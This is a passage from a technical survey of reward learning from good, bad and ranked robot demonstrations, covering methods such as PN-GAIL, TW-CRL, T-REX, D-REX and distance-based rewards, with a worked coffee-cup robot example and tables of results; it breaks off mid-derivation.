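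A classifier trained once on fixed sets of successes and failures can give arbitrary scores to behaviour unlike either set, and it can learn an irrelevant feature such as the colour of the cup. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, addresses the first problem by training the classifier and the policy together. The classifier estimates D, the probability that a step came from the policy rather than the demonstrations. The policy receives −ln D as its reward, which is higher for steps that resemble the demonstrations. The classifier then trains on the policy's new behaviour.

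*On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) instead rewards the policy for behaving differently from failed attempts. A classifier measures the difference, which provides frequent rewards in tasks that otherwise give them only rarely. Wu and Cao report performance competitive with existing methods. Differing from failures is weak guidance by itself, though, because a robot that never touches the cup also behaves differently from the careless operator.

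### When bad steps are common

GAIL treats every demonstrated step as equally worth copying. In 2019, Yueh-Hua Wu and colleagues published a version that gives each step a confidence score, the probability that the step belongs to an optimal demonstration. The scores for a small part of the data come from people or a known reward, and a classifier estimates the rest. GAIL then weights each step by its score.

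Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *PN-GAIL*, point out that a low-confidence action can outweigh a high-confidence one if it appears often enough. In their example, a state has a worse action with confidence .2 and a better one with confidence .8, but the worse action appears five times as often. Its total weight is 5 × .2 = 1.0, against .8 for the better action, so the classifier treats the worse action as more expert-like.

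Their correction, PN-GAIL, uses each demonstrated step as both a positive and a negative example. If r is its confidence, the step counts as behaviour to copy with weight r and as behaviour to reject with weight 1 − r. The classifier maximises

E_policy[ln D] + E_demo[r ln(1 − D)] + E_demo[(1 − r) ln D],

where E means an average over the policy's steps or the demonstrated steps. The last term is new. With an ideal classifier, the reward for a step becomes

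ln((p + q) / ((1 − r)p + q)),

where p is the frequency of the step in the demonstrations and q its frequency under the policy. However common a step is, this reward cannot exceed −ln(1 − r), which is 0.22 for the worse action and 1.61 for the better one. The 2019 method has no such ceiling.

If the policy currently picks each action half the time, the 2019 method gives the worse action a reward of 0.75 and the better one 0.64. PN-GAIL gives them 0.13 and 0.22, which is the right order. If training reached its optimum in this one-state task, the policy would pick the worse action 56 per cent of the time under the 2019 method and 28 per cent under PN-GAIL. The correction reduces the effect of frequency but doesn't remove it. If the worse action were 19 times as common, the policy would pick it 83 per cent of the time under the 2019 method and 70 per cent under PN-GAIL.

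Liu and colleagues also changed the classifier that estimates confidence. The earlier version tended to overestimate confidence on the labelled part of the data and underestimate it on the rest. Their version had a lower average error on all six simulated tasks. The error fell from 0.213 to 0.056 on a four-legged robot and from 0.362 to 0.286 on a swimming robot.

PN-GAIL achieved the highest returns on all six tasks when a fifth of the data had confidence scores. The clearest gain was on a pendulum task, where a mediocre policy had produced four times as many demonstrations as the optimal one. PN-GAIL performed almost optimally on this task, while the other methods failed. Liu and colleagues chose that ratio to expose the fault, so the result doesn't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary data. The comparisons on the other five tasks are more convincing because they used the demonstrations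 and scores published with the 2019 method.

The method also did well with fewer labels and with random noise in the scores. Random noise is a mild test, however, because human errors are often systematic. If annotators consistently overrate movements that look confident, the scores will be wrong in the same direction throughout the data.

### Giving later steps more weight

Confidence scores require someone to judge individual steps. *TW-CRL* derives step labels from the outcome of the run and the time instead. It assumes that a failed run ends in a trap state and that later steps are more likely to be in the trap. Each step t in a run of T steps gets the weight

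w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))^t, where f(t) = (e^(at) − 1) / (e^(aT) − 1).

The setting a controls how much more weight w(t) gives to steps near the end of a run. Steps in successful runs get the label +w(t), steps in failed runs get −w(t), and a neural network learns to predict the label from the state.

Suppose a robot carrying a cup of coffee starts to tilt it at step 52 of a 100-step run and spills it at step 61. With a = 0.1, a grasp at step 10 gets a label of about −0.001, the start of the tilt about −0.35 and the spill about −0.71. The method therefore barely penalizes the early grasp, but it penalizes every step after the spill more than the spill itself, even though the robot can no longer undo it. Setting the cup down at step 90, for example, gets a label of almost −1.

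TW-CRL starts with only successful demonstrations. It trains a policy by trial and error, adds the policy's own successes and failures to the data, and updates the reward. The failure data therefore covers the learner's own mistakes well, which failures from a human operator may not do. However, the robot needs a place where it can fail safely during training.

The tests compared the method with six others on eight simulated tasks. The table gives average returns over five training runs, and higher is better.

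| Task | TW-CRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 273.1 | 208.2 |
| Maze with traps and a shortcut | 253.1 | 196.3 |
| Maze with traps, no shortcut | 201.3 | 113.9 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| Humanoid standing up | 144,690 | 135,390 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,426 | 1,872 |
| Robot arm reaching | −5.98 | −5.97 |
| Robot arm pushing | −34.9 | −76.1 |

The gains are large in the mazes and the pushing task and negligible in two other tasks. The paper lists the same score, 196.3, with the same standard deviation, for both a rival method that learns from failures and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no demonstrations. One of the entries is probably a copying error.

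In the maze with a shortcut, the policy could take a route that none of the 35 demonstrations used. The weighting may explain this. Taken literally, the published maze settings (a = 2 and T = 300) give a weight above 0.5 to only the last four steps, so the labels contain almost no information about which route to take. TW-CRL still scored 221.3 when the goal could appear anywhere in that maze, although the demonstrations had shown it in only one area.

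Training without the failures was slower and reached slightly lower final performance in both trap mazes, with a larger difference in the harder one. Replacing the time weights with constant labels of +1 and −1 also hurt performance. So the failures help, but they account for only part of the lead over other methods.

TW-CRL suits tasks that progress towards an end. According to the TW-CRL paper, it does not transfer easily to repetitive movement such as running, where late steps are no more important than early ones. The method also needs tuning for each new task. For tasks without a clear success or failure, it labels runs by whether their total return exceeds a threshold, which requires an existing reward.

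### When a learned reward is worth the effort

Learning a reward adds a second training problem, because a policy must then be trained to maximize it. That training requires a model of the task, a simulator, or many real trials. If the cup robot will work in only one kitchen and the careful operator's demonstrations cover that kitchen well, cloning the good runs is simpler.

A reward is more useful when conditions change. Shiarlis and colleagues give the example of a factory where the shapes or sizes of parts change. The best sequence of operations may change too, but the description of a good finished product stays the same. A reward is also more useful when no single demonstrator is good enough to copy, but several have different weaknesses.

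Before the robot acts on a reward, the owner can test the reward by scoring new good and bad runs, including some with rare actions. The scores may show that the reward is flat near a hazard or that it favours a harmless habit of the careful operator. This check matters because training a policy to maximise the reward can lead it to exploit an error that a cloned policy would seldom encounter.

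## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Sorting runs into successes and failures discards the order within each group. If the owner of the cup robot has six good runs and six bad ones, the two groups give 36 preference pairs, while a full ranking of the twelve gives 66. The extra pairs compare runs within the same group, such as a small spill with a large one. The owner can also rank runs when none is good enough to count as a success.

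### Fitting a reward to the order

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. It needs only the recorded states, not the actions.

A person or a program first ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. The software then repeatedly draws two demonstrations and cuts a segment of equal length from each, 50 steps long in the robot tasks. A neural network assigns a reward to every state, and a segment's fitted return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration is better. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the fitted reward.

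Suppose the fitted returns are 3 for the better segment and 1 for the worse one. The difference of 2 gives the correct ranking a probability of .88, and the loss is −ln(.88), or 0.13. If the network swapped the two returns, the probability would be .12 and the loss 2.13. The push to widen the gap equals one minus the probability, so it is stronger for pairs in the wrong order (.88 here) than for pairs in the right order (.12).

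Comparing segments turns a dozen runs into thousands of training pairs but makes the labels less reliable. If one segment shows the careless operator carrying the cup level and the other shows the careful operator still grasping it, the label favours the grasp. In most of their Atari games, Brown and colleagues required the better run's segment to start no earlier than the worse run's. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one and encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses, which suits tasks where later steps are closer to the goal.

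### What T-REX achieved

The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning program, saved at intervals while it was learning, and the ranking used the true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX scored 221. The exception was Hero, where T-REX scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

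A policy can score highly even when the fitted reward is a poor measure of how well it plays. In Q*bert, the fitted reward predicted the true score poorly, yet the policy scored 32,346, against 800 for the best demonstration, because it had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

T-REX was also tested on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. It beat the best demonstrations on two of them at every level of demonstration quality. On the third, a four-legged robot, it did worse than the demonstrator at one of the two levels.

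The method tolerated some errors in the ranking. On a one-legged hopping robot, it still worked with about 15 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues created these errors by swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking, which is a mild test because neighbours often differ little in quality. They also paid online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority labels matched the true order in 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

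### Making worse runs with noise

Ranking demonstrations takes work, and some collections contain only runs of similar quality. In their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, Brown and colleagues avoid both problems with D-REX, a method that generates worse runs. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then replaces a share ε of the policy's actions with random ones. In the robot tasks, it generates five runs at each of 20 noise levels (values of ε) between 0 and 1. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, skips pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3, and fits a reward as T-REX does.

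This requires more noise to mean worse behaviour. Brown and colleagues support the assumption with a simple calculation. If the clone picks the best action with probability β and there are many possible actions, the expected share of other actions is

1 − β(1 − ε).

With β = .6, the expected share of wrong actions is 40 per cent without noise, 70 per cent at ε = .5 and 100 per cent when every action is random. The calculation assumes that β is the same in every state and that states are independent of one another. It also counts wrong actions but does not weight them by how much harm each one does.

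When there are only a few possible actions, adding noise to a clone can reduce its mistakes, contrary to D-REX's assumption. In D-REX's more general formula, the share of wrong actions changes with noise at a rate of β − 1/n, where n is the number of actions and β is the probability that the clone picks the best one. Noise therefore reduces mistakes wherever the clone picks the best action less often than chance would. The careless operator tilts the cup in 39 of every 49 carrying steps, or 80 per cent, and a clone would do the same. If the robot could only carry the cup level or tilted, random choices would tilt it half the time. Because D-REX ranks runs with less noise higher, it would then put the runs with the most spills at the top. Its stated requirement is that the demonstrations beat a purely random policy, but a demonstrator can do so over the whole task and still be worse than chance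 at one stage.

In the Atari games, Brown and colleagues found that clones without noise often got stuck, for instance by failing to launch a new ball in Breakout, so they set the lowest noise level to .02 rather than 0. The fitted reward also often gave a small bonus for staying alive, which the policy sometimes collected by sitting at the start screen. To prevent this, they added four recordings for each game of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. In effect, they had to supply a small bad set by hand. They acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky tasks.

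D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, again using the best of three training runs. In a separate test, a policy trained without demonstrations, using a reward of 1 for every step, shows which of the Atari results could come from survival alone.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
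| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

An agent trained on the constant reward outscores the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so D-REX outscoring the demonstration in those games is weak evidence that it learned what good play looks like. The results in Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing, and the agent trained on the constant reward scored almost no points.

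### Using the size of the difference

T-REX and D-REX record only which run is better, so a pair with noise levels of 0 and 0.3 gets the same label as a pair with levels of 0 and 0.9. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) also uses the total variation distance between the two policies that produced the runs. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of actions. It runs from 0 to 1 and, for two noisy copies of the same clone with continuous actions, equals the difference between their noise levels.

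Li and colleagues assume that the difference in return is proportional to this distance. In support, they prove that

|J₁ − J₂| ≤ (2 r_max / (1 − γ)²) × D,

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected discounted returns, r_max is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest distance between the policies in any state.

The bound shows that nearly identical policies must have similar returns. Proportionality also requires very different policies to have different returns, which the bound doesn't show. Suppose one policy always carries the cup around the left side of a table and another always goes around the right. The distance between the policies is 1 where the paths part, but their returns are equal if both deliver a full cup in the same time.

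The bound is also very loose. With r_max = 1 and γ = .99, a common setting, the multiplier is 20,000. But discounted returns must lie between −100 and 100, so two returns can differ by at most 200. The bound therefore adds information only when D is below .01, and the noise levels in the robot experiments are .05 apart.

Earlier work also gives a reason to doubt that performance falls in proportion to noise. According to Li and colleagues, a 2021 method called SSRR assumes that performance follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases. The same increase in noise can then affect performance a great deal in the middle of the curve and very little at the ends. For example, a robot that makes 60 per cent of its movements at random may already spill every cup, so it would do no worse at 90 per cent.

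The method doesn't depend on exact proportions, however. Li and colleagues considered training the reward to reproduce the distances directly, but had no good way to choose the scale. Instead, they use contrastive learning, which gives segments similar internal representations if their noise levels are similar and dissimilar ones otherwise. A ranking loss then determines which direction is better. The network is a transformer that reads several steps together, so the reward for a step can depend on the steps around it.

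The distance loss raised scores substantially on the two simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the demonstration scored 1,129, D-REX 1,724 and the new method 4,956. Without the distance loss, the new method scored 1,898. On the hopping robot, the new method scored 2,073 with the distance loss and 1,421 without it. The benefit was less consistent in the Atari games. The distance loss nearly tripled the score in Q*bert but made almost no difference in Breakout, and the score in Pong was slightly lower with it. These scores are averages over three training runs.

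The HalfCheetah results also show that two rewards can both rank whole runs almost perfectly, yet one can be much worse for training a policy. Li and colleagues used a common check on fitted rewards, comparing predicted and true returns on the training runs and 100 new ones, most of which were better than anything in training. The correlation was .989 for their reward and .986 for SSRR's, but the policy trained on SSRR's reward scored only 1,991.

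### Several tiers of weaker demonstrators

Sometimes the ranking applies to people instead of runs. A hospital might have records from specialists, experienced general practitioners and newer ones. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) uses an expert set and one or more weaker tiers, ordered by the average quality of their behaviour. It learns entirely from recordings, so a hospital could train a policy without having it practise on patients.

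SPRINQL first fits a reference reward with a two-part loss. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, which favours runs from higher tiers. The second pulls the rewards of all steps within a tier towards each other. This is crude for the cup task, because it pulls the reward for a careless operator's good grasp towards the reward for the spill that follows.

Each tier's weight is its average reference reward divided by the sum of all tiers' averages. If the averages are .90, .45 and .15, the weights are .6, .3 and .1. The policy then learns to match the weighted mixture of the tiers' visitation distributions, while a penalty keeps the learned reward close to the reference reward. Learning from fixed recordings tends to overestimate the value of actions, so a further term lowers the estimates.

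The weights are never negative, so the policy still learns to imitate even the lowest-tier demonstrations, including their spills. Only the reference reward discourages spilling.

Hoang and colleagues compared SPRINQL with methods that pool all the weaker data. DWBC and DemoDICE search the pool for expert-like steps to clone, and TRAIL uses it to learn how the environment responds to actions. They also compared SPRINQL with behaviour cloning that used SPRINQL's tier weights. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is roughly random performance and 100 is roughly expert performance.

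| Method | Five walking and running tasks, two weaker tiers | Same tasks, one weaker tier | Four robot-arm tasks, two weaker tiers | Same tasks, one weaker tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRINQL | 78.3 | 51.1 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
| Weighted cloning | 31.9 | 29.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| DWBC | 21.0 | 22.5 | 41.7 | 44.7 |
| DemoDICE | 12.1 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| TRAIL | −1.0 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |

Weighted cloning uses the same tier weights as SPRINQL but does far worse, so the weights alone explain little of SPRINQL's advantage. SPRINQL also does worse without the penalty that ties the reward to the reference, or without the matching of visitation distributions. Removing the matching leaves something close to an offline version of T-REX.

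SPRINQL lost 27 points on the walking and running tasks when it had only one weaker tier, while the other methods barely changed. This suggests that SPRINQL benefits from the order of the tiers, although removing a tier also removed 10,000 steps of data. With one weaker tier, DWBC scored 87.0 on the hopping robot, compared with 39.1 for SPRINQL.

The test data suited SPRINQL. Hoang and colleagues made the weaker tiers by adding random noise to an expert's actions, so the tiers were clearly ordered. They note that DWBC and DemoDICE rely on expert-like behaviour in the weaker data, and that these tiers had none. Tiers of human demonstrators would overlap more, because a beginner sometimes has a good run. SPRINQL also needs a lot of weaker data with reliable tier labels, and it became unstable on the four-legged robot when there was less of that data.

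### Going beyond the best demonstration

A policy trained on a fitted reward can outperform every run in the data, but it can also fail badly. Suppose the cup robot's owner has three runs, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres a second, and correctly ranks the slowest worst. Each run lasts ten steps, and the fitted reward for a step is twice the speed, so the returns are 2, 4 and 6.

The fitted reward, twice the speed at each step, ranks every pair of demonstrations correctly and always increases with speed. If the robot's top speed is 1 metre a second, reinforcement learning will train it to move at that speed, for a fitted return of 20 over 10 steps. Suppose the true reward is the same up to 0.5 metres a second but −1 for each step above that speed, because the cup spills. The robot's true return is then −10. None of the three demonstrations exceeds 0.5 metres a second, so both rewards give them the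 same returns, and more training on them cannot show which reward is correct.

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for a learned policy to beat the average demonstration, though not necessarily the best one. It applies when the fitted reward is a weighted sum of features and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1:

best possible return − average demonstration return > F + 2E / (1 − γ).

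E is the largest error in the fitted reward in any state. F is the largest difference, for any feature, between the expected discounted totals under the learned policy and the best policy. The demonstrator must therefore perform sufficiently worse than the best policy, the fitted reward must be accurate in every state, and the learned policy must behave much like the best one.

For a long carry with γ = .99, the best speed earns 1 per step, or 100 in total, and the three demonstrated speeds earn 40 on average. The gap is 60, so E must be below .3 to meet the condition, even if F is 0. At 1 metre a second, the fitted reward is 2 and the true reward is −1, so the error is 3, ten times the limit.

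This condition is hard to check in practice because E includes states that no demonstration reached. It is also not necessary, since T-REX beat the demonstrations in Q*bert with a reward that predicted the true score poorly.

The simulated robot tasks favoured extrapolation because they rewarded moving forward as fast as possible. A reward learned from slow runs therefore usually ranked faster runs correctly too. These results are good evidence that rankings can reveal a trend, but they provide little evidence about tasks where the trend reverses beyond the demonstrated range.

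A bad run that is faster than the best speed would help the cup robot much more than another slow one. Suppose the owner adds a run at .6 metres a second that spills, and ranks it below the other three. The old reward would give this run a return of 12, the highest of the four, so training has to change the reward. The new reward must start to fall at some speed between .3 and .6, although the ranking doesn't show where. A run at .5 that keeps the cup full, ranked first, would narrow the turning point to between .5 and .6. The owner can collect both runs safely with water in a plastic cup.

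If a fast run would be too dangerous, a limit on how far a demonstrator falls short of the best possible run can also expose the error. Suppose the owner knows that each extra .1 metres a second is worth .2 per step at low speeds, and that the run at .3 earns at most .4 per step less than the best possible one. If the reward kept rising at that rate up to the robot's top speed, the run would fall short by 1.4 per step. This exceeds the .4 limit, so the owner could reject that reward without spilling anything.

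## Scoring behaviour by its distance from good and bad demonstrations

Li and colleagues used the distance between policies to refine a ranking. Distance can also be the score itself. The cup robot then earns a higher reward the closer it stays to what the careful operator did, and nobody has to rank any runs. The simplest scores of this kind measure distance from a single set of demonstrations, called an anchor.

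### Distance from one good demonstration

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, compute rewards for recorded runs by matching each run to an expert's run. If a run has T states, each state holds 1/T of a pile of earth, and the expert's states divide an equal pile among themselves. The optimal transport distance is the least total cost of moving the first pile onto the second, where each move costs the amount moved times the distance. If μ_ij is the amount that the cheapest plan moves from state s_i of the run to expert state e_j, and c is the distance between the two states, the reward is

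r(s_i) = −Σ_j μ_ij c(s_i, e_j).

An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the labelled runs. Luo and colleagues report that, with a single demonstration, this method consistently matched training on the true rewards in simulated walking, maze and hand-manipulation tasks. Labelling a million steps took about a minute.

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, asked how much of this complexity is necessary. Their simplest alternative sets each state's reward to the negative of its distance to the nearest expert state. Another rule also uses time, comparing each step only with the matching part of the expert's run (the same time step if the runs are equally long).

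Suppose the careful operator carries the cup from a counter at position 0 to a table 2 metres away, and the recording contains positions 0, 1 and 2. One robot never leaves the counter. Another carries the cup the wrong way, from the table to the counter. The table below gives the average distance per step under each rule, where lower is better.

| Recorded positions | Nearest state | Optimal transport | Same time step |
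|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The nearest-state rule gives all three runs the same score. Optimal transport penalizes the robot that stays at the counter, because two thirds of its mass has to be moved to positions it never visited. But optimal transport doesn't account for the order of the states, so the robot going the wrong way gets a perfect score.

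These faults mattered little when the policy learned from fixed recordings. With the offline algorithm Luo and colleagues used, the nearest-state rule averaged 75.5 on nine walking and running datasets, compared with 73.5 for optimal transport. It also scored higher on six maze datasets (67.3 to 64.2) but slightly lower on eight hand-manipulation datasets (16.1 to 17.1). With a stronger algorithm, tuned separately for each rule, every rule averaged about 84 on the walking and running datasets, compared with 88.5 for the true rewards. So the earlier finding that distance-based rewards match true ones may depend on the learning algorithm.

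The results were very different when a simulated robot arm learned by trial and error. With two demonstrations per task, the nearest-state rule had a success rate of zero on all nine tasks. Optimal transport averaged 44 per cent and the same-time rule averaged 46 per cent. Smoothing the rewards raised the same-time rule to 49 per cent. A version of optimal transport that restricts matches to nearby times reached 50 per cent.

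Dong and colleagues attribute the nearest-state rule's zero to the missing time information, since a robot can earn a high reward by staying near the expert's starting state. However, plain optimal transport also ignores time, and it did nearly as well as the same-time rule. The cup example suggests that the nearest-state rule mainly lacks a penalty for skipping parts of the demonstration, and that adding the order of the states helps less. Order became more important offline as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 20. The scores of the two rules that ignore time fell, while the others held up.

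### Distances between camera images

*DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) uses a nearest-neighbour distance to improve robots that work from camera images and written instructions. It starts with a policy that has already learned from demonstrations. The policy's image encoder, a neural network, turns every image in those demonstrations into a list of numbers. When the robot later attempts the task, each new image gets a reward equal to the negative of its average distance to the ten nearest demonstration images, scaled to lie between −1 and 0.

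A robot could collect this reward by lingering in familiar early states, which is also a weakness of the nearest-state rule. The reward could also penalize an unusual movement that rescues a failing attempt. O'Mahoney and Havoutis therefore keep a large penalty at the end of every failed run. They use failures only as a label and don't measure the robot's distance from them.

A second network learns to predict how much reward remains at each point in a run. Steps that do sufficiently better than predicted, about 30 per cent of them, get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The policy then trains on every step, with that step's label added to the instruction. At run time, the instruction always includes "positive". The policy can therefore learn from poor steps without treating them as examples to follow.

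On a real two-armed robot, training with the distance reward raised success at unplugging a network cable from 46 to 87 per cent. The same procedure with a simpler reward, based only on success and the number of steps, reached 72 per cent. At removing the lid from a pen, the original policy succeeded 42 per cent of the time, the simpler reward 48 and the distance reward 52. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the gap between the two rewards on the pen task is only two successes. The 87 per cent is odd, since it would mean 43.5 successes out of 50. In simulation, the distance reward averaged 78.4 per cent and the simpler one 77.2, a gap that O'Mahoney and Havoutis consider small compared with the variation between training runs.

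They attribute the difference between the two physical tasks to what the camera can see. A cable that is still plugged in looks different from one that isn't, but the pen lid usually slips out of a grasp that looks correct, and no distance between images can measure a weak grip. Distances can also respond to irrelevant changes. When the simulated lighting changed, the distance reward did 2.3 points worse than the simpler reward. This difference is within the noise, but we would expect it if a harmless change of lighting makes an image look unfamiliar.

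### What counts as close

The choice of units can change which behaviour is closer to a demonstration. Suppose a careful operator holds a cup level at some point in the room. One robot holds its cup at the same point but tilts it by 20 degrees, and another holds its cup level but 0.3 metres away. If the software records positions in metres and angles in degrees, the distances are 20 and 0.3, so the tilted cup is much further from the demonstration. If it records positions in centimetres instead, the distances are 20 and 30, so the level cup is further away.

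Summarizing a whole run can remove the difference between good and bad behaviour. In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) turn each run into a summary, such as its final state, its list of actions or its total reward. They compute optimal transport distances between the summaries of different policies and derive a score that can steer training towards or away from a behaviour. If the summary is the final position of the cup, a robot that spills all the way to the table is at distance 0 from one that spills nothing.

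An alternative is to learn the distance from experience. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, train a network to estimate the probability that two states are close, meaning only a few steps apart. They label a pair of training states as close if both come from the same run and are at most n steps apart, and as distant otherwise.

They tested this in a simulated world of four connected rooms. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates, but the robot has to go through a doorway to get from one to the other, and the learned measure accounted for the walls. In another world, the robot sensed its surroundings only through a laser scanner, which measures distance in every direction. The difference between two scans is a poor indicator of the distance between the places where they were taken, so the learned measure had a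 larger advantage in this world.

The method, GCSL-NF, uses this measure to learn from missed goals. If the robot sets out for one place and ends up in another, the run is still a good example of how to reach the places it did reach. For the original goal, the method adjusts its estimate of how likely each action was to lead there, using the similarity between the final state and the goal as the target. If the similarity is 0.1, the estimates move towards 0.1, with less weight on earlier actions. The robot's own failures serve as the negative reference, so nobody has to collect a set of bad demonstrations.

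In a navigation task with an obstacle, learning from both successes and missed goals worked best. An agent that learned only from relabelled successes got stuck, and one that learned only from missed goals was slow to learn. Across five tasks with a fixed set of actions, GCSL-NF matched or beat five other methods and was the only one that reliably learned to push an object to a target.

However, states that are close in time can differ in quality. A full cup and a spilled cup can be one step apart, so a network trained this way would rate them as close, even though the robot can't undo the spill. Zhang and colleagues also found that the measure can fail to distinguish unrelated places that produce similar observations.

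### Using the bad set as a second anchor

Adding bad demonstrations as a second reference means the score can show whether a robot that deviates from the expert is getting closer to the bad behaviour or further from it. Distance from the expert alone shows only how large the deviation is.

Suppose each behaviour is a point on a plane, with the expert at (0, 0) and the bad set at (4, 0). The table compares four possible scores, where "good" is the straight-line distance to the expert and "bad" is the straight-line distance to the bad set. A higher score is better in every column.

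| Behaviour | −good | bad | bad − good | bad / (bad + good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 3 | 2 | .75 |
| (2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0 | .5 |
| (0, 5) | −5 | 6.4 | 1.4 | .56 |
| (−6, 0) | −6 | 10 | 4 | .625 |

The second column of scores uses pure repulsion, which ranks (−6, 0) first and the expert third. This is the same failure as the cup robot avoiding spills by never going near a cup.

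The difference between the distances gives (−6, 0) a score of 4, the same as the expert's. From the expert's position, each step directly away from the bad set adds the same amount to both distances, so every point on that line gets the same score. A policy that has moved out along the line therefore can't improve its score by moving back toward the expert.

The ratio gives the two different scores, .625 and 1, and only a behaviour at distance 0 from the expert can score 1. The ratio still penalises errors less on the far side of the expert. For example, the point (−2, 0) scores .75, the same as (1, 0), although it is twice as far from the expert.

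A ratio near .5 is ambiguous because the behaviour may be midway between the anchors or resemble neither. When a behaviour is far enough from both anchors in any direction, the two distances are almost equal and the ratio approaches .5. That is why (0, 5) scores higher than (2, 0) even though it is much further from the expert. Reporting the sum of the distances alongside the ratio makes these cases easy to distinguish, since the sum is 4 for (2, 0) and 11.4 for (0, 5).

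The ratio has the same form as the output of a classifier. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, use the fact that an ideal classifier trained on expert and weaker data outputs

expert density / (expert density + weaker density).

This would equal the ratio in the table if each density were inversely proportional to the distance from its anchor. But a density depends on how often the demonstrators did something, while a distance depends only on where the behaviour lies. A score based on distance therefore looks clear even for behaviour that nobody demonstrated, where it may be meaningless.

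### How strong the push should be

The difference score has no tie if it gives the bad set less weight. Write g for the expert, b for the bad set and λ for the repulsion weight:

S(x) = λ d(x, b) − d(x, g).

The triangle inequality states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so d(x, b) is at most d(x, g) + d(g, b). Substituting this into the score gives

S(x) ≤ λ d(g, b) − (1 − λ) d(x, g).

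The first term on the right is the expert's own score. If λ is below 1, the second term lowers the upper bound for every other point, so the expert scores higher than any other point. With λ = .5, for example, the expert scores 2 and (−6, 0) scores −1. With λ = 1.5, the same two points score 6 and 9, and scores increase without limit further out.

The same argument applies to sets of demonstrations if d is the distance to the nearest member of the set. The good demonstration furthest from the bad set then gets the best score. It could be the safest run or just the most unusual one.

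The guarantee fails for distances that break the triangle inequality. One is cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers), which Luo and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both use. Suppose the bad set lies 45 degrees to one side of the expert and a candidate lies 45 degrees to the other. The candidate is .29 from the expert and 1 from the bad set, while the expert is .29 from the bad set. With λ = .5, the candidate scores .21 and the expert only .15.

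Squared distances also break the inequality. The score λ d(x, b)² − d(x, g)² is highest at

x = (g − λb) / (1 − λ).

Suppose the expert is at 0, the bad set is at 4 and λ = 0.5. The best point is then −4, which is as far from the expert as the bad set is, but on the opposite side. It scores 16, while the expert scores 8. The best point is −1 when λ = 0.2 and −16 when λ = 0.8, and there is no best point when λ is 1 or more. The weight α in the KL objective of Hoang and colleagues also has a critical value of 1.

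Overshooting helps when the expert could be better and quality keeps improving in the direction from bad to good. Suppose the cup moves at 0.1 metres a second in the bad run and 0.3 in the good run, but the best speed is 0.5. With squared distances and λ = 0.5, the best-scoring speed is 0.5. The margin for error is small, because raising λ to 0.6 gives 0.6 metres a second, which spills the cup.

Overshooting is harmful when the good behaviour is an exact target. If the careful operator keeps the cup level and the careless one tilts it 20 degrees to the right, λ = .5 gives a tilt of 20 degrees to the left. A single weight for all features would apply the same correction to speed and tilt, so overshooting is safer when limited to features where someone knows that more is better.

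### Subtracting failed attempts from a target

In *Ergodic imitation*, Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (2021) describe a task by how much time demonstrations spend in each region of the state space. They build a target by adding the time from good demonstrations and subtracting the time from bad ones. A controller then moves the robot so that the time it spends in each region matches the target as closely as possible. A motion that matches perfectly is called ergodic with respect to the target.

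To make this comparison, they express each demonstration as a set of Fourier coefficients, which are averages of cosine waves over the states it visits:

c_k = (1/T) ∫ F_k(x(t)) dt.

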